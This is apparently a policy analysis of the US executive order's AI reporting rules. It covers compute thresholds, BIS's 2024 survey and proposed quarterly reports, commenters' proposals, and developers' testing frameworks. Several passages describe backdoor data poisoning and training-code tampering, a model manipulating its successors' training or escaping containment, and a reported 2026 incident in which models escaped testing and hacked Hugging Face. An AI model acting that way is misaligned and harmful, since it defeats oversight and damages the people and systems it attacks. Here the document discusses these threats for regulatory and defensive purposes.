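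Far smaller organizations could reach the threshold for biological models. A thousand H100s at 40% utilization would do 10²³ operations in about three days. BIS did not explain why it left these models to a separate survey, but it designed the quarterly reports for large technology companies, and many developers of biological models would not have fit that description. A model trained only on DNA might not even be a dual-use foundation model, since the definition requires broad training data.

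### How many companies and models qualified

BIS estimated in the Federal Register that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. That range is wide for an agency that had surveyed the leading developers eight months earlier. BIS may have left it vague to keep the developers' answers confidential.

The proposed duties applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. They could cover universities as well as businesses. A Chinese company training a model in China would not have had to report to BIS, no matter how many Americans used the model.

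BIS also wrote that the model threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It cited an April 2024 study in which Epoch AI identified 81 models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Epoch AI later estimated that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, one of the largest models of that period, took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, half the threshold. The duties would therefore have covered mainly models that companies were still training or planning.

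*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3 as the first model in Epoch AI's data above the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order, so much of its training presumably took place while the order was in force. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10²⁵ operations, the only other model with an estimate above 10²⁶ was Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI considered that estimate speculative. By 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

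No such list gives a firm count, because most developers keep their compute secret. Outsiders can estimate it from test scores, but when Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, with the threshold in the middle of that range. In its wider database, Epoch AI treats even "confident" figures as accurate only within a factor of three. BIS would therefore have had to rely on the developers' own numbers.

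Projections made in 2025 suggested that the count would soon grow quickly. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and over 200 by 2030. It counted a model and its fine-tuned versions as one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a 90% range of 45 to 148 such models by the end of 2028.

More recent evidence points to a lower number, at least for one leading developer. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some had used considerably less. The totals include fine-tuning,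 according to backslashN. Nesov guessed in the same thread that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶.

The number of chips needed for very large runs helps to explain this. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had an estimated 500,000 at the time, and also needed them for experiments and for answering users' questions.

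### What a compute trigger leaves out

The order gave no reason for choosing 10²⁶ operations, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the figure arbitrary. Later proposals for international agreements differ widely in their thresholds. Among those compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the threshold for government licensing or monitoring of training ranges from 10²² to 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold for prohibiting it ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

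A more serious objection is that a model's ability depends on more than training compute. Better data, new model designs and more efficient training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Models trained at a fixed compute threshold are therefore more dangerous every year. McCandlish attributed many of Anthropic's recent gains to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even without much larger training runs.

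In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which can transfer much of the larger model's ability with little computation. By the formula above, training a model of 30 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of such output takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of the threshold. BIS would have counted only these operations, not those that went into the larger model.

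If someone downloaded the weights of a model above the order's computing threshold and trained it further, the modified version was arguably still "trained using" that much computing power. Under the proposed rule, only the company that conducted the large training run would have had to report, so a person who removed a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning would not.

Developers can also get better answers by using more computation when someone uses the model. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 generate long sequences of intermediate steps before they answer, and this computation is not part of training. Its effect is large enough that Epoch AI did not try to infer the training compute of o1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro from their test scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the graded results. BIS classified this as training but did not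 specify whether the operations used to produce the attempts counted.

These gaps had practical consequences in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying solely on the 10²⁶ threshold had kept the incident outside the scope of regulation.

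### The case for using compute anyway

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know roughly how many operations a large training run will take before the model exists, because they have to reserve chips and plan the run months ahead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds as an indirect but objective measure that allows early intervention.

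A compute threshold also leaves developers less room for judgment. Two engineers may disagree about whether a model "substantially" lowers the barrier to a biological weapon, but they should get similar compute totals from the same training records once they agree on how to count. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold also exempts almost all small companies and university laboratories without a special rule.

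The alternatives have problems too. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. BIS's definition of training did include that stage.

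Most of the objections are also weaker against a reporting duty than against a license or a ban. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to answer some questions, and BIS learns that the model is harmless. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes a compute threshold as an "initial filter", and BIS used it as one, asking about security and test results only after a company had given notice. Even *Data-Centric AI Governance*, which argues that compute thresholds are futile, favors public disclosure of developers' compute use.

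This defense works for harmless models above the threshold but not for dangerous ones below it, because the government would hear nothing about them. The order addressed this by calling for regular updates to the threshold. Whether to raise or lower it depends on the purpose of reporting. If the government wants to follow the few largest projects, it has to raise the threshold as training runs grow, and BIS seems to have had this in mind when it wrote that updates might limit the number of companies affected. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* suggests a way to do this automatically. It forecasts that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would apply to about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028.

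If the government instead wants to hear about every model with a given dangerous ability, it has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026 and expects this to affect it more than most other developers, because it believes it trains models more efficiently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in a post to the same figure in a draft bill by Anthropic, predicting that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

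Sacks has a point about the numbers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of 10²⁵ operations would therefore have cost about ten million dollars, which a well-funded startup can afford. But the order's duties were much lighter than the regulation Sacks feared, and for reporting alone, the lower threshold of 10²⁵ now seems better. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the government would hear little about most of the Claude models released in 2026.

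The cluster threshold could have made up for part of this. Under the proposed rule, a company that acquired a large enough cluster would have had to notify BIS regardless of what it trained there, and BIS had to ask about any dual-use foundation models, which the rule defined by capability rather than compute. A developer whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ operations might therefore have had to describe them because of its hardware. This would have worked best for companies that owned their data centers, because one that rented its machines could have argued that the cloud provider, not the developer, had acquired or come into possession of the cluster.

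## The January 2024 survey and the proposed quarterly reports

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin requiring reports, which was probably too little time to propose a regulation, collect public comments and issue a final version. BIS could move faster under its existing rules for surveys of the defense industrial base. Those rules required companies to report only when BIS sent them a survey, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*. BIS sent one on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, and published a proposal for regular reports that September.

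### What is known about the survey

BIS sent the mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described it that week at an event at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She said the department would require companies to tell it "every time they train a new large language model" and to share their safety data for review. Wired reported the remark, and *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* repeats it.

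That would have been a continuing duty, but Bullock notes that the survey was a one-off. BIS later wrote in the Federal Register that its proposed rule would require companies to report any changes since they had answered the survey. This suggests that companies had not been reporting each new model in the meantime.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order*, published on 29 January 2024, says that developers "now must share" vital information, especially safety test results, and must also report large computing clusters. However, BIS had chosen the survey's recipients for their work on models, so a company that owned a large cluster but developed no models may not have received it.

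*White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), by the law firm Akin, lists ownership of training data among the things companies had to report. It should list ownership of model weights instead. Harris and Jaikaran's table has the same error.

Neither the White House nor BIS named the companies in these documents, and BIS did not describe the survey's questions or the answers when it published the proposed rule. BIS did mention companies that had "already submitted complete information via the survey", so at least some had presumably answered in full. Representative Jay Obernolte questioned Raimondo about the reports at a budget hearing in June 2024, but the exchange in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) is about the legal authority to require them, not what companies had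 reported.

The best evidence about the survey's questions is a letter from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies. SIIA was commenting on the proposed rule, but it also asked BIS to revise several parts of the survey, which gives some idea of what they covered. One part collected scores on benchmarks (standard tests) of a model's general performance. Another dealt with evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

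SIIA also objected to a focus on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment. It wanted the questions to reflect the limited role of outside evaluators, who in its view could not usually decide whether a model was suitable for release. BIS had probably asked about both pauses and outside evaluators. If so, the survey was broader than the order's list of required information, which includes red-team results but not general performance scores.

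### A year under the proposed rule

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the proposed rule on 9 September 2024, it called the January survey a pilot. The rule would have required companies to email BIS, without being asked, if they were conducting a training run above the threshold or acquiring a large enough cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The emails would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and each would have had to identify the runs and clusters planned for the following six months.

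BIS would then have sent the company questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days from receiving them to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to submit a corrected version, and BIS could have kept sending it back until it was complete. BIS could also have asked for clarification, which the company would have had to provide within seven days unless it requested more time. The proposal did not mention extensions of the other two deadlines, and BIS set no deadlines for itself.

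The table shows how the rule, had it taken effect, would have applied to a hypothetical developer over a year. In March, the developer decides to start a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations on 1 September and finish it on 15 December. The dates on which BIS acts are arbitrary.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 April | The developer emails its notice, which covers plans up to 15 October and so includes the run |
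| 1 May | BIS sends questions |
| 31 May | Answers are due |
| 10 June | BIS tells the developer that its answers are incomplete |
| 24 June | The corrected answers are due |
| 1 July | BIS asks for clarification of two answers |
| 8 July | The clarification is due |
| 15 July | The next notice covers plans up to 15 January and includes the same run, so BIS sends questions again |
| 1 September | Training starts |
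| 15 October | The developer sends another notice, with the run still under way |
| 15 December | Training ends |
| 15 January | With no other large run or cluster planned, the developer states that it has nothing to report |

BIS would have learned of this run four and a half months before it began, early enough to ask about security while the developer could still improve it. BIS could not have received red-team results for the model until training was under way.

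After its last notice of a run or cluster, a company had to state in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. The developer in the example would have sent the last of these statements 18 months after the first. If it had planned another large run in the meantime, it would have had to send a normal notice and answer questions again.

### Where BIS's explanation and the rule differ

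The preamble and the operative text of the proposed rule differ on whether companies would have to report past activities. In the preamble, which explains the agency's intent, BIS wrote that companies would report activities that had occurred during the quarter and those planned for the next six months. The operative text, which would become law, requires a notice from anyone who "engages in, or plans" to engage in a large run, but the clause on what the notice must contain mentions only planned activities.

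In the example, this matters in January, when the developer has just finished its model and can now test it but has no further run planned. If the notice covers only plans, the developer can state that it has nothing to report, BIS sends no questions, and the test results may never reach the government.

The preamble's version of the procedure would have avoided this gap. Under that version, a developer confirms in each of the seven final statements that nothing has changed since the last report, which it could not have done if it had new test results. BIS could also have argued that a company that had trained a model during the quarter had "engaged in" a reportable activity. The gap would rarely have mattered for the largest developers, since they usually have another run planned and BIS could have asked about finished models in the next round of questions. The rule would have worked worst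 for a company that trained one very large model and then stopped.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted the rule to cover past work explicitly. Its *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed that a company's first notice summarize everything relevant it had done so far and its current safety and security measures. Later notices would describe changes.

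The preamble also presents BIS's catch-all category, "other information", as a requirement of section 4.2(a)(i). The order lists only three kinds of information, as Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024), a law firm's summary, correctly shows. The preamble's next paragraph refers to "obligations 1–3", so the extra item may have been added late in drafting. It mattered because the operative text made "other information" a topic that BIS's questions "must address". The same sentence also let BIS ask about unlisted topics, so the rule was open-ended in two ways.

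Two of the safety groups that commented found omissions in the operative text. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, pointed out in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) that the order's four red-teaming subjects appear in the preamble but not in the rule itself. METR wanted BIS to add them, along with a reference to NIST's draft guidance on misuse risks.

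METR also found an ambiguity in wording that BIS had copied from the order, which referred to mitigations "to improve performance on these red-team tests". If a test measures how well a model helps someone build a biological weapon, better performance means a more dangerous model. METR suggested writing "improve safety" instead.

The other omission is computing clusters. All four topics for BIS's questions are about models or risks, although the order required owners to report the location and total computing power of each cluster. BIS could still have asked for these facts, but the list did not require it to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of highly advanced AI, proposed adding a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters.

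### The estimated burden

BIS estimated in the Federal Register that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. With 15 companies, the most BIS expected to report, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about two months' work for one person.

SIIA and two other trade groups did the same calculation, and all three considered the result too low, though none gave a figure of its own. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* calls it a vast underestimate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) explained that a report would involve the teams responsible for computing infrastructure, modeling, evaluation and red-teaming, as well as lawyers and the business staff who forecast customers' need for computing power.

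The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also treated 333 hours as the maximum that BIS expected per company. That figure is the minimum average, because dividing the same 5,000 hours among fewer companies would have meant more hours for each. Five companies would have averaged 1,000 hours each.

The Center for AI Policy, a group that advocated AI safety legislation, thought the cost of reporting was minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running clusters, which seems right. At $300 an hour, the 333 hours BIS estimated would cost about $100,000. If a run of 10²⁵ operations costs roughly $10 million, one at the reporting threshold costs about $100 million. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, a year of reports would have cost about 1% of such a run. The demand on particular staff is a better reason for concern than the money, since those who understand a model's test results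 are often also preparing its release.

BIS planned to issue the questionnaire under the control number it already had for industrial surveys, without seeking separate approval. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, people can ignore a federal request for information unless it displays a valid control number from the White House budget office. According to BIS, most of its industrial surveys ask about topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and production, and some include a few non-standard questions. Almost every question in a survey about red-teaming and model weights would have been non-standard.

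### How often companies should report

Public comments closed on 11 October 2024. Apart from those who disputed BIS's legal authority, most commenters accepted the idea of regular reports and argued about their design. Their clearest disagreement was over frequency.

Industry wanted fewer reports. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for two a year instead of four, and more time to answer questions. SIIA and CCIA proposed reports once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce once a year. Their main reason was the burden on companies. CCIA added that BIS would struggle to review so much information so quickly, and asked for 60 days to answer follow-up questions instead of 30. SIIA worried about start-ups, though few could have afforded a training run or cluster above the thresholds.

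Safety groups wanted to keep quarterly reports and add urgent ones in between. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supports quarterly notices. MIRI considered them generally appropriate but wanted companies to report an unplanned run above the threshold promptly, for example within one business week. Otherwise, a developer could start a risky run just after sending its notice, and BIS would not hear of it for three months. MIRI also suggested adjusting the interval between reports to the typical length of a large training run.

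Chaudhry proposed a one-week deadline for a different event, the discovery of an unexpected dangerous capability in a model. The *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, likewise recommends special reports on sudden breakthroughs.

The two sides were closer than their requests suggest. MIRI thought reports would be too rare only if they came less than once every six months, and Anthropic asked for one every six months. A rule requiring reports twice a year, and notice within a week of unplanned training runs and alarming test results, would have given developers most of the relief they wanted. BIS would also have learned about the most urgent matters sooner than under the proposed rule. Developers rarely start a run of this size without months of preparation, so they would have had to send few notices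 of unplanned runs.

Annual reports would have been much weaker because each notice covered only the next six months. A company that reported every April would not have had to mention a run it started in November and finished in March. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce did not propose extending the six-month period.

The trade groups also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported and still used. The order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the proposed rule covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one, which seems to describe a single event. CCIA wanted companies that had already reported a cluster simply to confirm that it was still operating. BIS had said in the preamble that companies with no changes could send "a simple notification to that effect", but it did not put this into the operative text.

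### What BIS could ask

According to Bullock, OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. It also wanted BIS to use the answers solely to ensure the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, a purpose taken from the order. SIIA similarly asked for requests "narrowly tailored" to the national defense, and warned that collecting too much data would make it less useful to BIS. CCIA wanted BIS to develop a standard questionnaire in an open consultation and to consult again before changing it.

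Companies wanted fixed questions but freedom in how they answered them. SIIA asked for more open-ended responses because a yes or no could mislead. For example, a developer may prevent some kinds of misuse in the application without changing the underlying model. An answer about the model alone would then understate the product's safety. SIIA also called existing benchmarks imperfect and open to gaming, and expected the field to replace them, so it wanted BIS to revise its questions as testing improved. That request was in tension with the demand for a predictable questionnaire, although consultation could have reconciled the two.

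Safety groups mostly wanted BIS to ask for more. MIRI's list of possible questions takes up about half of its 11-page letter. On clusters, it suggested asking about:

- the number and types of chips, and the connections between them
- power consumption and long-term contracts with electricity suppliers
- the split between training models and running them for users
- large customers, including those below the reporting threshold, who might be trying to avoid it
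- procedures for shutting the cluster down

On the last point, MIRI mentioned a fire at a French data center, where cutting the electricity took three hours because there was no universal switch. MIRI wanted to know whether operators could stop a cluster quickly in an emergency, including one caused by dangerous AI development.

MIRI's suggested questions for developers went further. They covered new training methods, unpublished efficiency gains, internal forecasts of AI progress, the use of AI to speed up the company's own research, and employees who had recently left, especially those with access to sensitive information. MIRI argued that important advances might increasingly happen inside companies and never be made public, in which case officials would have to ask about them to keep the thresholds up to date. This is a good argument for questions about efficiency. But a list of former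 employees would have been hard to defend as narrowly tailored, and OpenAI's wish for limits is understandable.

Chaudhry concentrated on red-team results. The proposal would have required companies to submit their raw data and describe the evaluators anonymously, including their expertise, experience and any conflicts of interest. Chaudhry wanted raw data because averages can hide the most dangerous results. In Chaudhry's example, 100 biology experts try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and on average the model makes them 10% more capable than other methods would. That average could include ten experts who gained 20% and ten who gained nothing, and the danger is severe enough that the government needs to know about the 20% gains.

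Raw records of every test might have overwhelmed BIS in the way SIIA feared. If companies could not share them, Chaudhry suggested reporting the range and distribution of the results instead. That would have revealed the extremes in the example with far less material to read.

METR suggested more specific tests. For biology, these included multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, a benchmark of laboratory research skills, and studies comparing how well people plan a biological attack with and without a model's help. For cyberattacks, METR suggested a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, among other tests. It also wanted BIS to ask for the results of internal surveys on how much employees expected AI progress to speed up over the next year. METR expected new tests to supplement or replace these over time.

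Standard tests would have let BIS compare companies, which is hard when each developer chooses its own tests. In this respect, METR's suggestion resembled OpenAI's request for standardized information, although METR wanted BIS to learn much more. The Center for AI Policy also agreed with industry that BIS should state more clearly in the final rule what information it required.

IAPS and CCIA both wanted outsiders to help develop the reports. CCIA wanted close consultation with industry, especially companies likely to exceed the thresholds, while IAPS proposed involving a wider range of groups. To keep companies from having to report the same things in different ways, SIIA asked BIS to coordinate with other governments, particularly the European Union, which was then drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI.

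### Protecting and sharing the answers

Everyone who wrote about data security wanted BIS to protect the reports better. A foreign intelligence service with stolen copies of the reports would have learned which companies were planning large models and how they guarded those models. Bullock reports that Anthropic also asked for secure handling.

Much of the criticism concerned email. SIIA warned that people often encrypt an attachment and send the password in a separate message, so an intruder with access to the inbox gets both. It suggested a secure portal like the one the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses for software companies' security declarations. The Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. METR was willing to keep email if BIS published an encryption key, so that only authorized staff could read the messages.

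The proposed rule required companies to use email only for the quarterly notices and statements. BIS would have instructed each company how to submit its detailed answers, and might have chosen a more secure method. But even a short notice could be sensitive, because it would reveal a training run months before the company announced it.

CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether it would do so. BIS had already promised confidentiality under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act but had not explicitly mentioned requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

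The commenters disagreed more about sharing within the government. OpenAI's proposed limit on how BIS could use the information would have discouraged wide circulation. MIRI wanted BIS to sort information into three levels of secrecy. Algorithmic secrets, the location of model weights and cybersecurity details would get the strictest protection. Results of dangerous-capability tests could go to selected agencies, such as the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, and BIS could circulate low-risk general information more freely. MIRI also warned against using the sensitivity of the data as an excuse for inadequate reporting.

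IAPS suggested that BIS might eventually become a clearing house that would receive safety and security reports, sort them and pass them on to the bodies that needed them. The Center for AI Policy thought BIS could hold regular meetings with the Pentagon's AI office to find out which developments mattered to the military.

The safety groups had a strong practical argument for sharing the reports with other agencies. BIS specialized in export controls and industrial surveys, and a report about help with biological weapons would have been of little use if no biologist read it. But each additional agency with a copy would have increased the risk of a leak. MIRI's levels handle this trade-off better than a single rule for all the answers. METR made the simpler request that BIS issue guidelines on how it might share the information inside and outside the bureau.

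### Information from other sources

Under the proposed rule, BIS would have depended heavily on what companies chose to tell it. Chaudhry and IAPS both wanted employees to be able to report directly to BIS, and IAPS wanted third parties to be able to do so as well. Chaudhry argued that employees were likely to notice a dangerous capability first, and might fear retaliation if they raised it internally. A company could also mislead BIS deliberately, or its researchers might honestly disagree about what a test meant while the official report gave only one interpretation. The three trade groups did not discuss the idea in their letters.

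Chaudhry also proposed a national registry of large collections of advanced AI chips. Chip makers would report large sales, data centers would report the chips they had installed, and developers would report the hardware used for each training run. BIS could then compare these reports. Within a year, sellers would have to start checking where the chips were by measuring how long a signal took to reach a chip and return. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a short delay proves that the chip is nearby.

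This would have been a much larger system than the one BIS proposed, and Chaudhry acknowledged that some of the later steps might exceed the bureau's authority under the order. But BIS could have verified little on its own. A developer that willfully understated its training compute and left out a bad test result would have committed a crime, but the rule gave BIS no routine way to find out.

### Thresholds and open-source developers

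The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, made the most basic objection to the thresholds. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* argues that BIS should choose models by their performance because computing power is a poor measure of risk, and notes that NIST's draft guidance assessed risk by capability.

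But NIST's guidance addressed how to manage models' risks, whereas BIS had to decide who must report a planned training run, before there was any performance to measure. The Center for AI Policy supported compute as an interim measure. MIRI called it imperfect but the best available, and expected that BIS might have to lower the threshold. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years later a developer could match the performance of a model trained at the threshold with an eighth of the compute.

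Chaudhry suggested lowering the cluster threshold to 10¹⁹ operations per second, a tenth of the proposed figure. Running at full speed, such a cluster would perform close to 10²⁶ operations in one quarter. BIS would then have heard about most clusters that could complete a reportable training run between two quarterly notices. SIIA and CCIA wanted BIS to adopt the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that companies would calculate compute consistently, but they did not propose new figures. CCIA also found the definition of training unclear and asked for a list of activities that did not count as training.

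The Center for Data Innovation was also concerned about open-source models, which developers release for anyone to download and modify. Contributors to these projects often work informally and in different countries, and it may be unclear who owns or possesses the resulting model. The center feared that having to track ownership and security would discourage people from contributing, and asked BIS to adjust the requirements.

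This concern was mostly misplaced, because the duty to report a model fell on the organization that conducted the large training run, not on volunteers who later improved the model. The center's objection to the questions themselves was stronger. Once a developer has published its weights, it can't say who has them, and asking how it protects them from theft makes little sense. BIS could have dealt with this by asking such developers about security before release and about their reasons for publishing.

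## Notice of training runs, in the order and in developers' frameworks

The first reporting duty, in section 4.2(a)(i)(A), covered current and planned training and the protection of the training process. The order's text in the Federal Register did not specify what companies had to include when describing planned work, such as a start date, a location or an expected size. BIS copied the wording into its proposed rule almost unchanged, so the details would have depended on the questions it sent each company.

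### How someone could tamper with training

An attacker can corrupt a model by tampering with its training data. Developers collect much of their text from public websites, so an attacker can plant material there without breaking into the developers' systems. In a typical data-poisoning attack, the planted examples teach the model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and then to do something harmful, such as writing code with a hidden security hole.

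An intruder or a disloyal employee could also alter the training code. A small change might reward the wrong answers or drop the examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. The code also depends on many software packages that outsiders maintain, and an attacker could corrupt one of those.

Such damage is hard to find after training, because it sits in billions of weights that nobody can read directly, and testers are unlikely to try the exact phrase that triggers the behavior. This is a good reason to ask about the protections around the training process as well as the finished model.

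Developers' frameworks came to cover some of the same subjects as the order. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defined graded sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. All the company's models then fell under ASL-2, and more dangerous ones would need the stricter ASL-3. ASL-3 included "lifecycle security", which meant trying to keep compromised components out of the systems used to develop models. Anthropic expected to do this by keeping a software inventory, checking file integrity and controlling how it bought hardware.

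Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, considers two further threats to the process. The first is insiders, so the policy recommends that developers of very advanced models limit what even their chief executive can do unobserved. The second is AI itself, since a model used heavily in a company's own research might manipulate the training of its successors. For models that can automate such research, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious training processes or data. The order's phrase "sophisticated threats" could include an AI system, although its drafters were presumably thinking mainly of foreign hackers.

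### Why the government would want early notice

Some risks arise before a developer releases a model. Anthropic's first policy (2023) separated the risks of people using a model from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one. A thief might steal the weights before launch, or a model might escape while employees were using it. Anthropic also decided to judge a model at its most dangerous stage, for example after pre-training but before training it to refuse harmful requests. A government that learned of models only at release would have missed these earlier risks, and would never have heard of a model kept for internal use.

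With early notice, officials could also line up specialists to read the test results, or warn a developer about a known hacking campaign before training starts, since they cannot undo a theft.

It is hard to tell from a planned training run what the model will be able to do. In 2023, Anthropic promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training, including the chance that the model would reach the next safety level. But it described these forecasts as information for people such as its executives and board, not as firm commitments. A developer notifying BIS of a planned run would have faced the same uncertainty.

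### When the developers promised to test

The first versions of the three leading frameworks tied tests for dangerous capabilities to effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods. If a new method gets the same performance from half as many operations, each operation counts double. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data. If N and D grow at the same rate, a sixfold rise in C multiplies each by the square root of six, or about 2.45.

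Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as saying it would evaluate all its frontier models, including at every twofold rise in effective compute during training. Google DeepMind said only that it was "aiming to" test at every sixfold rise and for every three months of fine-tuning progress.

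How often these tests fell due depended on the pace of AI progress. In 2024, Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018, combining annual growth of 4.2 times in raw compute, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times from improvements made after pre-training. At that rate, effective compute doubles in a little over two months, quadruples in just under five months and grows sixfold in about six months. Raw compute alone would take nearly a year to quadruple, so a schedule based on it would have required fewer than half as many tests.

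A model can keep improving while testers work, so the developers also needed a safety margin. Anthropic's 2023 tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that only just avoided triggering the warning could then grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. Google DeepMind planned its early warnings around the same factor of six but also waited for a sixfold increase between tests, which left almost no margin for the time that testing takes.

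Anthropic found both the margin and the timetable difficult. In an October 2024 review, kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had also not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. The 2024 policy dropped the fixed margin and lengthened the interval to six months, because testing every three months had made teams favor frequent tests over better ones. Companies that objected to quarterly reports could have cited this experience, although BIS wanted them only to report every quarter, not to test that often.

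These schedules set when a developer should test its models, but did not require it to report to the government. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic shared its results with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on changes to the policy. A designated officer also sent both of them a quarterly report on how well the company was carrying out its commitments. Anthropic promised to publish results where possible, but only after it had deployed the model. OpenAI's testing team reported to an internal Safety Advisory Group.

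### A worked example

Suppose a developer's best model took 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. On 1 September, the company tests that model for the last time and starts training a successor, which will take 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the reporting threshold. The run performs 10²⁴ operations a day and lasts 102 days. The example treats effective compute as equal to raw compute and assumes that the company had settled its plans by early April. The table shows what would have been due under each framework's first version and under the proposed rule.

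| Date | Operations so far | What falls due |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | None | First notice to BIS |
| 15 July | None | Second notice to BIS |
| 15 October | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | Third notice to BIS |
| 20 October | 5 × 10²⁵ | OpenAI's test at a twofold rise |
| 1 December | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | Three-month checks by Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| 9 December | 10²⁶ | OpenAI's next twofold test and Anthropic's fourfold test |
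| 11 December | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Training ends |

The run would not trigger Google DeepMind's sixfold test, because it ends before reaching 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. BIS would have learned of the model more than six months before the earliest of these tests.

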